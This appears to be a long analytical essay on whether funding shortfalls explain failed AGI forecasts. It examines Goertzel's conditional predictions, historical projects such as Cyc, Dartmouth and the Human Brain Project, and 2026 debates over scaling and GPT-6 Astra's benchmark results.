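In an online discussion that included Yudkowsky, Goertzel wrote that, as far as he could recall, all his projections for his own work had assumed adequate funding. He thought it reasonably likely that his design could lead to human-level AGI in three to ten years. He estimated that $10 million a year for a decade ($100 million in total) would be ample to find out whether the design was good enough, though with care and luck $1.5 million a year for three years ($4.5 million in total) might achieve amazing results. He said he would consider the work about equally worthwhile if it took five times as long as he expected, or 15 to 50 years.

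The reply is logically sound, because a conditional forecast can't fail until someone meets its condition. But it can't succeed until then either, so a person who makes ten such forecasts and never gets the money has given investors no more reason to trust the eleventh. And if a project's leader decides what counts as "adequate" funding, the leader can spend $5 million, fail, and then say that the project needed $10 million. Goertzel's 2010 budget was better in this respect because it specified the sum, the staff, the time and the goal, so a funder could have held him to it.

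People also tend to drop the conditions from conditional forecasts. In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", the Singularity being the point when superhuman AI transforms the world. The ten years were on the condition that "we really tried". In 2007 he said that nobody was making a concerted effort to fund the field, but at the 2009 summit, The New Atlantis reported, he said that he had just seven years left. He may have been joking, but counting down from 2006 makes sense only if the forecast had no condition, because a ten-year project that hasn't started still needs ten years.

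In the 2007 talk, Goertzel also proposed 2020 as a date by which powerful AGI was quite possible, given a concerted funding effort, and said that Novamente might get there in five years with enough money if everything went right. OpenCog's public roadmap later listed full human-level AGI for 2019 to 2021. Those dates were wrong, but an OpenCog developer said the project's schedule depended on funding, which would make the roadmap's forecast impossible to score.

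The American fusion programme shows how to do this more carefully. In ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), the US Energy Research and Development Administration gave different dates for a demonstration power plant depending on how hard the government tried. It called the five options "Logics":

| Option | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
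|---|---|---|
| Logic I: research at an arbitrary level | Might never be built | No total |
| Logic II: moderate expansion | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV: accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V: maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

From Logic II to Logic IV, a faster schedule makes the project slightly cheaper, mainly because it means fewer years of running costs. Only the maximum effort costs much more. So the date depended on how much the government would spend each year, and hardly at all on the total.

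The government didn't follow the faster plans. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* describes major funding cuts in the 1980s and 1990s, and says that the United States never built another major facility on the path after the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor. Even Logic II had called for $571 million in 1996, measured in 1978 dollars. The programme received $244.1 million that year, according to AIP's *Fusion Energy Advisory Committee's Report on Restructured Program* (1996). A dollar then bought less than half of what it had in 1978, so the programme received less than a quarter of the Logic II budget in real terms.

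The lack of a reactor in 1998 doesn't refute the Logic III forecast, since nobody paid for Logic III. It is consistent with the warning under Logic I, but it is weak evidence for that warning, because a technology that could never work would also have produced no reactor. ERDA's plan is better than "five years if funded" because people could check much of it along the way. TFTR was due in mid-1981 and first ran in December 1982, about a year and a half late. The planners scheduled a review of the leading design, the doughnut-shaped tokamak, for 1979, and had later dates of about 2004 and 2007 for alternatives if the tokamak fell short. They also knew how hot and dense the fuel had to be, and for how long, for the power output to equal the power input.

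Goertzel had no measure like this last one. He promised obvious and dramatic progress within three to five years, but an investor who visited after two years would have had no number to judge it by. Even with their measure, ERDA's planners said they couldn't quantify how the risk of failure differed between the five options.

### Funders want a demonstration first

Goertzel had spoken to a fair number of people who could afford $25 million. He said many were interested and would pay if they had enough confidence in the project, but it was hard to give them that confidence. Their local university's AI expert would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. Even Ray Kurzweil, a famously optimistic futurist, had predicted 2029, so an investor who believed him could wait until about 2025 to think about it. Few donors would read 900 pages, and Goertzel's short papers didn't contain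 enough for a serious evaluation. He concluded that he probably needed a demonstration that would do for AGI what Sputnik had done for space flight, but building one would take substantial funding.

Many new companies have this problem, and they usually solve it with a small product that does a little of what the big one will do. CogPrime was badly suited to that. If the ability appears only when most of the parts are in place, a good design that is 40 per cent finished will look much like a bad one at the same stage.

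Investors couldn't tell which AGI designs had even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of working. Such a chance at something worth $250 billion would be worth $25 million, and human-level AGI might be worth far more than $250 billion, but that reasoning would justify funding almost anyone with a design and a budget. The first $25 million was also meant to produce only a system with a toddler's abilities.

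Like Goertzel, Peter Voss and Mlađan Jovanović think neglect has held AGI back. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), they suggest that no project has had both the right theory and adequate funding. They say that only a tiny number of the tens of thousands of AI researchers work directly on AGI, meaning that their work is an identified step in a detailed overall plan to achieve it. They don't count research on generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. They blame incentives, since academics need publications and companies need impressive demonstrations. Both pressures lead to what they call the "Narrow AI Trap", where programmers use their own intelligence to solve a particular task instead of building a system that could work out the solution. Novamente is a good example, because paid projects largely determined which parts of the design it built.

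Part of the shortage comes from how direct work on AGI is defined, though. Someone who hopes to reach AGI by improving language models, without a detailed plan, doesn't count, however much money and effort go into the attempt. Voss and Jovanović also say that early AGI systems will do very poorly on existing benchmarks. That may be true, but it makes projects harder for funders to judge, since a promising one and a hopeless one would both be expected to score low. Voss runs Aigo.ai, which has its own AGI design. He says in *The Secret is Out* that the company checks each milestone with its own benchmarks and with standard cognitive tests. The standard tests are more useful to outsiders.

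Voss and Goertzel also disagree about which design to fund, so a donor in 2023 who accepted that only money was missing would still have had to choose between them. Goertzel's CogPrime is a cognitive architecture, a system meant to include all the essential structures of a mind. Voss and Jovanović argue that existing cognitive architectures are far too modular and lack a deep theory of learning. They don't single out CogPrime, but it is an obvious candidate for the criticism because it joins separate algorithms through a shared network.

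### What happened after 2010

Goertzel later got more money, though not in the form he had asked for. In 2010 he expected enough to pay a handful of people for two years. He later became chief executive of SingularityNET, which set out to build a decentralised network for AI services. In December 2017 the company sold about $36 million of its digital tokens. This was more than the $25 million budget, but the company had to build its network, so the sale doesn't show that CogPrime got its 33 people for five years. By 2024 Goertzel had contributors in countries including Ethiopia, Brazil, Russia and China. He told Koetsier that people working on the practical obstacles to designs like his were finding it much easier to raise money than before ChatGPT.

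By then the team was working on Hyperon, a successor to OpenCog. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) says that the original project came from a period when hardware and data were insufficient for rapid experimentation, so progress came largely from thinking about the nature of intelligence. In 2010 Goertzel had believed that the computers of the day were enough. Both statements could be true, because a computer might be able to run a finished system but be too slow to try out hundreds of unfinished ones, which a project with several unsolved research problems needs to do. A patron in 2010 could have paid for the staff, but a budget of that size could not have bought the hardware of 2023.

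The design has also changed since 2010. In the 2024 interview Goertzel guessed that transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, might end up as 20 per cent of the final AGI architecture. Transformers date from 2017, so a team funded in 2010 would have had to start without them. Goertzel doesn't think they are strictly necessary, but he thinks they could speed things up a lot.

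Goertzel (2025) still calls Hyperon "A Practical Path to Beneficial AGI and ASI" in the title of a conference paper (ASI is artificial superintelligence). According to an enthusiastic article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Hyperon was supporting pilot projects in games, bioinformatics, mathematical tools and social robotics by 2025. The article isn't strong evidence, and the projects it lists look more like Novamente's commercial work than like the AGI toddler. In early 2026 Goertzel named Hyperon as one of several approaches that might produce a breakthrough.

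Goertzel's more recent forecasts are easier to score because he has mostly stopped making them conditional on funding. At a conference in Prague in 2018, he said the field already had the core algorithms but needed to connect them differently, and that human-level AI was less than ten years away. World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* also reports a light-hearted final round in which the speakers had to name a date. Kenneth Stanley of Uber AI Labs said between 20 and 2,000 years. Goertzel chose 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, and said he would delay AGI until then to have a great party. In 2024 he told Koetsier that AGI was three to eight years away. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, he called a breakthrough in 2026 possible but not probable, and gave 2027 or 2028 as his best guess.

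As of 5 December 2026, the birthday forecast has three days left. It was a joke, but scoring it would still require a definition of AGI. In 2024, Goertzel defined AGI as a machine with the general intelligence of a really smart human on their best day. The head of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI said in September that AGI was here, but neither specified a definition or a test, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) by the AGI Society, which Goertzel chairs.

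Goertzel's dates could also turn out right even if his design contributes nothing. If a company reaches human-level AGI in 2027 with a system built mainly on language models, his forecast will have been good, but nobody will know whether CogPrime would have worked. A smaller prediction of his has already come true this way. He predicted that AI might make progress in 2026 on the Clay Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and OpenAI's systems, not Hyperon, solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations.

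## What happened when AI designs were given large budgets

Goertzel never got the team he wanted, but a few others have had both a plan for intelligent machines and someone to fund it, sometimes for decades. If a promising design and money were enough, at least some of them should have got roughly what they expected when they expected it.

### Dartmouth: ten people for a summer

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten people to spend two months looking for ways to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought a selected group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems. The proposed work came to less than two person-years, compared with 3,000 for Turing's sixty workers. The organisers did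 not promise that the 1956 workshop would build a thinking machine in one summer, although people often tell the story that way, and they gave no date for human-level AI. Their boldest claim was a conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

The organisers didn't have a design either. Their proposal is a list of seven topics, including neural networks, self-improvement and the role of randomness in creative thinking. They thought computers might be too small for many of the brain's higher functions, but they saw the main obstacle as "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". The IBM 701, which one of them had helped design, had 73,728 binary digits of memory. Turing had thought the imitation game would need about 13,600 times as much. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous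 AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) points out that anyone who expected AI on such a machine was also assuming that most of the brain's processing is wasted.

McCarthy requested $13,500 for two months, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, and the Rockefeller Foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy doubted that the group had spent even that. The money came through only in December, when most people already had plans for the summer. Some invitees never came, and nearly all the others made short visits that didn't all overlap. McCarthy recalled "no real joint work", but he traced some later results to the meeting, including part of the idea for his programming language Lisp.

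So the proposal's condition, that a selected group would work on the problem together for a summer, was never met. But attendance doesn't seem to have been the main problem. McCarthy said in 2006, in a remark quoted by Muehlhauser, that the workshop fell short of his expectations mainly because AI was harder than the organisers had thought. This seems right, since machines that use language well took another six decades. Armstrong and colleagues consider the proposal an unusually plausible plan by the best-qualified people of the time, but badly wrong. They attribute the error to the organisers' assumption that, because they could capture part of an everyday concept in a formal model, they could also capture the rest.

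### Cyc: forty years of hand-written common sense

Cyc had a full-time team with steady funding, which Dartmouth had lacked. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. The commercially successful AI programs of the day were expert systems, which applied a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. They failed on cases outside their specialty because they had no common sense. Lenat planned to write common sense down by hand, as statements in a formal language. Once Cyc contained enough of these statements, it was supposed to learn the rest by reading.

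Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, estimated the work from the size of a one-volume encyclopedia. It had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, and they assumed that one person could enter a paragraph a day:

30,000 paragraphs ÷ 200 working days a year = 150 person-years

They gave a total, which implies a number of working days that they did not state. It is close to the 165 person-years that Goertzel later asked for. They expected to need roughly a decade.

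The plan also included checks. In autumn 1985 each new article needed dozens of new common-sense entries, and the team guessed that this would fall to about one entry for every ten articles after the first few thousand. If they could not represent an example of each of the roughly 400 kinds of article within a few years, they wrote, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". A funder could have held them to that, but these checks mostly measured how well the team was filling the database. It was a separate hypothesis that a full database would make a machine that could learn for itself. The team did intend to connect Cyc to other AI programs and see whether they improved. But if they didn't, the team could already explain the result by saying that Cyc might still be too small for the benefits to appear.

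Lenat's team soon turned from the contents of encyclopedias to the common knowledge their writers leave out, such as that a person has to be awake to eat. In their midterm report, *CYC*, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued that the project might conclude within another five years. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that the project was moving towards being able to support learning from text.

| Year | Work done | What the team expected |
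|---|---|---|
| 1985 | First articles entered | Most of a one-volume encyclopedia in about a decade |
| 1990–91 | Five to six years of work | Learning mainly by reading from 1994 or 1995, at about 10 million facts |
| 1995 | 100 person-years, about 1 million hand-written axioms | Great progress in learning and language over the next ten years |
| 2001 | About 1.5 million assertions | 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from volunteers online |
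| 2023 | 2,000 person-years, tens of millions of assertions | Possible combinations with language models |

Cyc had real but narrow abilities. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which Lenat wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, gives an example of its reasoning. The question is whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc assumes the person is not smiling, then combines rules about parents loving their children, and about people being happy when someone they love achieves something, until it reaches a contradiction. It therefore concludes that the person is smiling, and the chain of steps explains why. The rules hold only by default, so the result is a strong argument but not a proof. A general theorem prover would be far too slow on millions of such rules, so the team wrote over 1,100 specialised reasoners for common kinds of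 question, and Cyc could often build an argument of a hundred steps in seconds.

By 2016 a company called Lucid was selling applications of Cyc. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), doctors could ask it to find patients with bacteria after a particular heart operation. A version for banks flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other.

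Cyc never began to learn on its own at the scale Lenat had expected. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence after a total of 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is thirteen times the 1985 estimate, but the comparison isn't exact because the estimate covered data entry for an encyclopedia that the team stopped trying to finish.

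The rate of entry is more informative than the overrun. By 1995 the team had produced about 10,000 axioms per person-year, and the average over the whole project was about 15,000. If Cyc had started to teach itself, the project average should be far higher than the 1995 figure. This check is crude. Lenat himself called the number of assertions a red herring, since one good general rule can replace a million specific ones. Liu also found that the cost of an assertion fell about sevenfold after 2015, but this may only be because business rules that are already written down are easier to enter. Either way, Cyc passed 10 million facts without the change Lenat had predicted at that level.

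More money would probably not have helped Cyc much. It had a staff of about fifty for four decades, and when the company tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the reporting chains grew longer.

Lenat thought researchers kept looking for a "free lunch", such as a statistical method that would spare them the work of encoding knowledge. In 1995 he offered as evidence two sentences in which the police arrested the demonstrators, one because "they" feared violence and the other because "they" advocated violence. He argued that statistics about words can't determine who "they" are, so somebody had to write the knowledge by hand first. Language models trained on text now handle such sentences easily, without hand-written axioms. Lenat was right that a machine needs vast background knowledge to understand ordinary language, but he was wrong about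 how it would have to get it, and forty years of funding for one design didn't correct the mistake. He did acknowledge in 1995 that he had started out "knowing we had little chance of success".

### Faster logic and a copied brain

The United States had formed MCC, Lenat's first patron, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The Japanese government announced this ten-year plan for intelligent computers in 1981. The planned machine would use many processors to draw logical conclusions in parallel from large stores of knowledge. The planners hoped it would converse, translate and interpret pictures. They set a hardware target of 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, when a typical workstation managed about 100,000. Work began in 1982 at a new institute in Tokyo, with researchers on loan from electronics companies. The project cost more than $300 million.

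The engineers built the parallel machines and reached roughly the lower end of the speed target. But the project produced nothing close to a computer that could hold an ordinary conversation, and when the government offered the software for free in 1992, few companies wanted it. One cause was that ordinary commercial computers had improved so fast that special-purpose ones were no longer worth buying. Another was the design, because a program that can't work out what "they" refers to still can't when it runs a thousand times faster. Cyc's money went to the other half of much the same idea, and its builders had the opposite problem. Their system had plenty of knowledge, but they constantly struggled to make it reason over that knowledge quickly.

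Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, proposed to copy the brain instead of designing a mind. In a TED talk in July 2009, he said of building a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years". He was already running Blue Brain, which simulated small pieces of rat brain on a supercomputer. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as a flagship research programme, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years.

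In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. After a mediation report the following year, Markram lost control of the project, which moved towards shared databases, brain atlases and computing tools. By its end in 2023 it had spent around €600 million and involved more than 500 researchers. It produced useful tools but did not simulate a human brain. Blue Brain's best-known result, from 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a young rat. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many.

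Markram could say, like Goertzel, that nobody met his condition, since the large grant came four years after the talk, was smaller than planned, and went increasingly to other things. But his critics' main scientific objection would have applied at any budget. Nobody had measured how the neurons of a human brain connect, or how each kind behaves, in nearly enough detail to build a copy. Claude Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organisers, had raised this problem in 1963, in an article that Muehlhauser quotes. Even with ten billion artificial neurons, Shannon wrote, "we would, by no means, know how to connect them up".

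This failure is a little surprising, because brain simulation was supposed to need only hard work. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues distinguished "grind", where effort and resources reliably reach the goal, from "insight", where someone must have a new idea, such as how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Project managers can often predict how long grind will take, but insight is much harder to schedule. They thought predictions about scanning a human brain and simulating the scan were among the few with a convincing case that the work was grind. The Human Brain Project doesn't refute them, because it never had such a scan, and Markram's team filled in most of the rat's connections with statistical rules. But the project suggests that the grind includes inventing the instruments, so the ten-year estimate looks like a guess.

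### Paying for a search instead of a design

DeepMind and OpenAI also had rich patrons, but they weren't funded to build a particular design. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, with AGI as the stated goal. In a 2011 interview, Legg, a former student of Hutter's, gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance by 2028. The company's general approach was to combine neural networks with learning from rewards, and it tested its ideas on games.

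In December 2013 DeepMind described a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from pixels. It beat earlier programs on six of them and an expert human player on three. Google bought the company the next month for a reported £400 million, when it had perhaps 75 staff. By 2018 Google was covering losses of £470 million a year. The researchers kept changing their methods. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games, and its successor in 2017 learned without them and played better. After other companies succeeded with large language models, DeepMind built those too.

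OpenAI changed course even more. In December 2015 its backers, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, pledged $1 billion to the new non-profit laboratory, which said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this over the next few years. Donations eventually totaled more than $130 million. For several years much of the laboratory's work was on game-playing programs and a robot hand. Meanwhile, a few researchers were training language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next word in a text. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it the following year for GPT-1, a model with 117 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Training it took a month on eight graphics processors, a trivial cost for a laboratory of that size.

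The large sums came afterwards. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote fairly coherent paragraphs. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, and GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI later closed its robotics team. McCarthy had recommended finding the ideas first and starting a Manhattan Project second, and OpenAI followed that order, except that the key idea came from another company. The donors of 2015 had paid for able staff to spend several years trying things, dropping most of them, and recognising good results.

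Fast feedback probably explains much of the difference. Armstrong and colleagues, summarising research on expert judgement, report that experts do far worse when feedback is slow or absent. With a game score or a measure of prediction error, researchers can learn within hours or days whether a change has helped. Lenat believed his method would succeed only after reaching a critical mass of knowledge, so a disappointing decade did not rule out success in the next one.

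DeepMind and OpenAI are only two cases, however, and they support limited conclusions about funding. Vicarious, a Californian company founded in the same year as DeepMind, also aimed at general intelligence. It raised more than $100 million and ended up as part of Alphabet's industrial robotics business in 2022. Writers looking for lessons about funding rarely mention it. Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had a schedule for AGI that outsiders could have checked, so their success with language models is no evidence that funding can produce AGI by a promised date.

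### How much the failures prove

If a fully funded design for AGI had a 5 per cent chance of working, four such designs in a row would all fail 81 per cent of the time. So the failures of Webmind, Cyc, the Fifth Generation project and the Human Brain Project are about what we should expect, even if money is essential and a fifth design would succeed. They are stronger evidence against relying on designers' confidence. If confident designers had a 50 per cent chance of success, four failures in a row would happen only 6 per cent of the time.

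That calculation assumes the four projects were chosen before their outcomes were known, but they were chosen afterward. People remember them partly because they make good cautionary tales. This selection bias matters less than usual because no forgotten project built human-level AGI, but it can still hide partial successes and make past promises look more extravagant than they were.

Muehlhauser found that the optimism of early AI forecasts has been exaggerated. Many histories of AI cite Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in context Simon also expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs, including some kinds of problem solving. In 1970 *Life* magazine attributed an even more famous forecast to Marvin Minsky, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky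 denied making it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, but 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about useful expert systems. He knew of only three published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all of them extrapolations from computer power. If he is right, the Fifth Generation project failed as an AI project, but it is doubtful that it was an attempt at AGI.

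The published forecasts were poor, whether or not they were tied to a project. Armstrong and colleagues analysed 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when AI would arrive. Leaving out dates after 2100, the experts' predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. More than a third put AI 15 to 25 years from the year they were made. Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in such collections, since about 70 per cent of the 65 individual forecasts he examined came from the first AI scientists, one close-knit circle of futurists, or a single series of interviews. But if the pattern holds more widely, a designer's predicted date is weak evidence of when AI will arrive, even if the design is good, and a missed date is weak evidence that the design is bad.

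A patron at the time might have struggled to tell whether the optimists or the sceptics were right. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that AI's early successes would not extend to harder problems. He had no background in computing, and Armstrong and colleagues admit that by every reasonable measure the Dartmouth organisers should have been better guides. Muehlhauser tried to imagine how he would have assessed the field in those years. He thinks he might well have believed optimists like Simon and Minsky if he had studied it for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly to people like them. After more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with sceptics such as Shannon, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus.

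## Are today's AI systems a workable design for AGI?

In 2026, anyone can test the AI systems that optimists and sceptics disagree about, an advantage that funders choosing between the two sides did not have in 1965. Companies build the strongest systems in much the same way. They train a large neural network to predict text and other data, then train it further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, such as writing code that passes its tests. Then they run the model as an agent. A program gives the model a goal, then carries out each action the model chooses and returns the result, until the work is finished.

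If today's AI systems are a workable design, scaling them will lead to human-level AGI, with only ordinary improvements such as cleaner data or better tools. Scaling means training with more compute and data without changing the basic method. This could be enough even if no existing system is close to AGI, so it is a different claim from saying that AGI is already here. Some people accept most of the method but think that one or two discoveries are still needed, because today's systems lack some ability that more compute won't give them.

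Much of the confidence in scaling comes from a measured regularity. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their errors at predicting text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The other letters are constants. They estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, so ten times as many parameters cuts the second term by a little more than half, and ten times as much text cuts the third by a little less than half. The formula helps in planning a training run, but it only covers predicting text. Nobody knows how low the prediction error would have to be for a model to do an accountant's job, or whether any level would be enough.

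### Who thinks scaling is enough

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, comes closest to claiming that today's AI systems are a workable design for AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called it a detail whether a future system is a transformer or stores its memories in its weights (its parameters). He cares whether it can learn from people and adapt to what they need. He thought OpenAI's previous model, its new GPT-6 Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. At Astra's launch on 3 September 2026, he told reporters he thought the company had reached AGI, but left it to others to decide.

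Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, was less cautious, writing three days later that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that NVIDIA sold OpenAI the chips and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. A bigger problem is that Huang had already made the claim in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, and if AGI existed then, Astra can't have been its arrival.

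Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks today's AI systems are missing something but expects AGI soon. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. The Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻's *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) follows his forecasts through the year, from very likely within five years in April, to three to five years in June, to two to three by October. But he also told CMSWire, a trade publication, that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs", such as continual learning and better memory, though he also saw plenty of room to improve known techniques. His forecast therefore includes a guess about how soon any such breakthroughs will come.

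Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, is sure that AI will one day do everything people can do. He said so in a 2025 speech, and *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark in September 2026. He was using the argument from the brain, so the remark doesn't concern any particular method. In November 2025 he told an interviewer that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, because models generalise much worse than people.

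Yann LeCun, who pioneered the neural networks used for images, thinks large language models are a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, puts them at roughly a quarter of intelligence in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Huang that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The research firm Forrester, which quotes Marcus's reply in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, thinks AGI has arrived in a barely competent form and that critics keep raising the standard towards superintelligence.

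Nearly all of these people have a stake in the answer. Sutskever, LeCun and Sutton have each founded a company that will look much more attractive to investors if scaling falls short, while NVIDIA benefits in the same way if scaling works.

A survey of less prominent researchers should be less affected by this problem. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76 per cent chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The same month, Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash* that many researchers saw the companies' claims about AGI as marketing spin.

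It is hard to judge whether the survey's respondents were right. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, only in September 2024, and most of the work on agents came later. Respondents can say that scaling alone did fall short if they count these advances as new approaches, but their answer is harder to defend if the advances count as scaling. The question also set no date, so Hassabis could have answered "unlikely" and still expected AGI by 2029. The 76 per cent is a fair measure of opinion in early 2025, before most of the relevant evidence existed.

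### Testing GPT-6 Astra

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society compared its results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It found no generally accepted test. The main scores were:

| Benchmark | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Work done by agents | 59.3% |
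| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through typed commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automation tasks | 41.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9% |

These numbers are not final. OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

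ARC-AGI-3, the test that has attracted the most attention, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When it came out in spring 2026, even the best models scored below 1 per cent. Semafor reported that its creator, François Chollet, said a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. Scores then rose rapidly over about five months.

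Astra has two scores because ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. The foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that its standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other harness also keeps OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

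ARC Prize ran each harness at six reasoning levels. With the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. With the other, it never fell below 96.7 per cent, even with reasoning switched off. The weights were the same throughout, so the difference comes from what the model can remember. The higher scores are probably the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their train of thought after every move. The lower ones are better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too.

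ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the test's games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike most of the world. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told the Australian Computer Society that the test measures one specific part of AGI. He doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is general by definition.

Other tests on the AGI Society's list are broader, but Astra has direct results on only some of what they measure. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a program must produce something its designers can't explain. The Coffee Test requires a machine to go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The Robot Student Test requires it to enrol at a university and earn a degree, which Astra almost certainly could not have done in a week. The Nilsson Employment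 Test measures whether a machine can do the jobs that people are paid to do. It comes closest to the definition of human-level AGI but is one of the slowest and most expensive to run.

The list also includes ten tasks from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if AI systems can do fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027, and Marcus will give $2,000 if they can do eight or more. At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91 per cent sure of winning to expect to break even. The tasks include learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. A reader who commented on the bet objected that the last two are closer to superintelligence, and that seems right, since almost no humans could do them.

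### Mathematics and original reasoning

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are the best evidence against the common argument that language models only recombine what people have already written. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. The AGI Society notes that the proof came from an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra, and that Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore better evidence about the method than about whether Astra is AGI.

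The originality of OpenAI's method is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which doesn't need an outside force. Even if Buckmaster is right about the method, AI systems did a large part of the reasoning in both proofs and had no existing text to copy the answer from.

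Mathematics suits this training unusually well, though, because a proof checker can verify exactly when a model has succeeded. The model also didn't have to come up with the problem itself. Hassabis has proposed a harder standard, the "Einstein Test" (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). It would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A system could fail this test and still be human-level AGI, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed it. But the proofs make it much harder to argue that original reasoning is what today's systems lack.

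### Learning on the job

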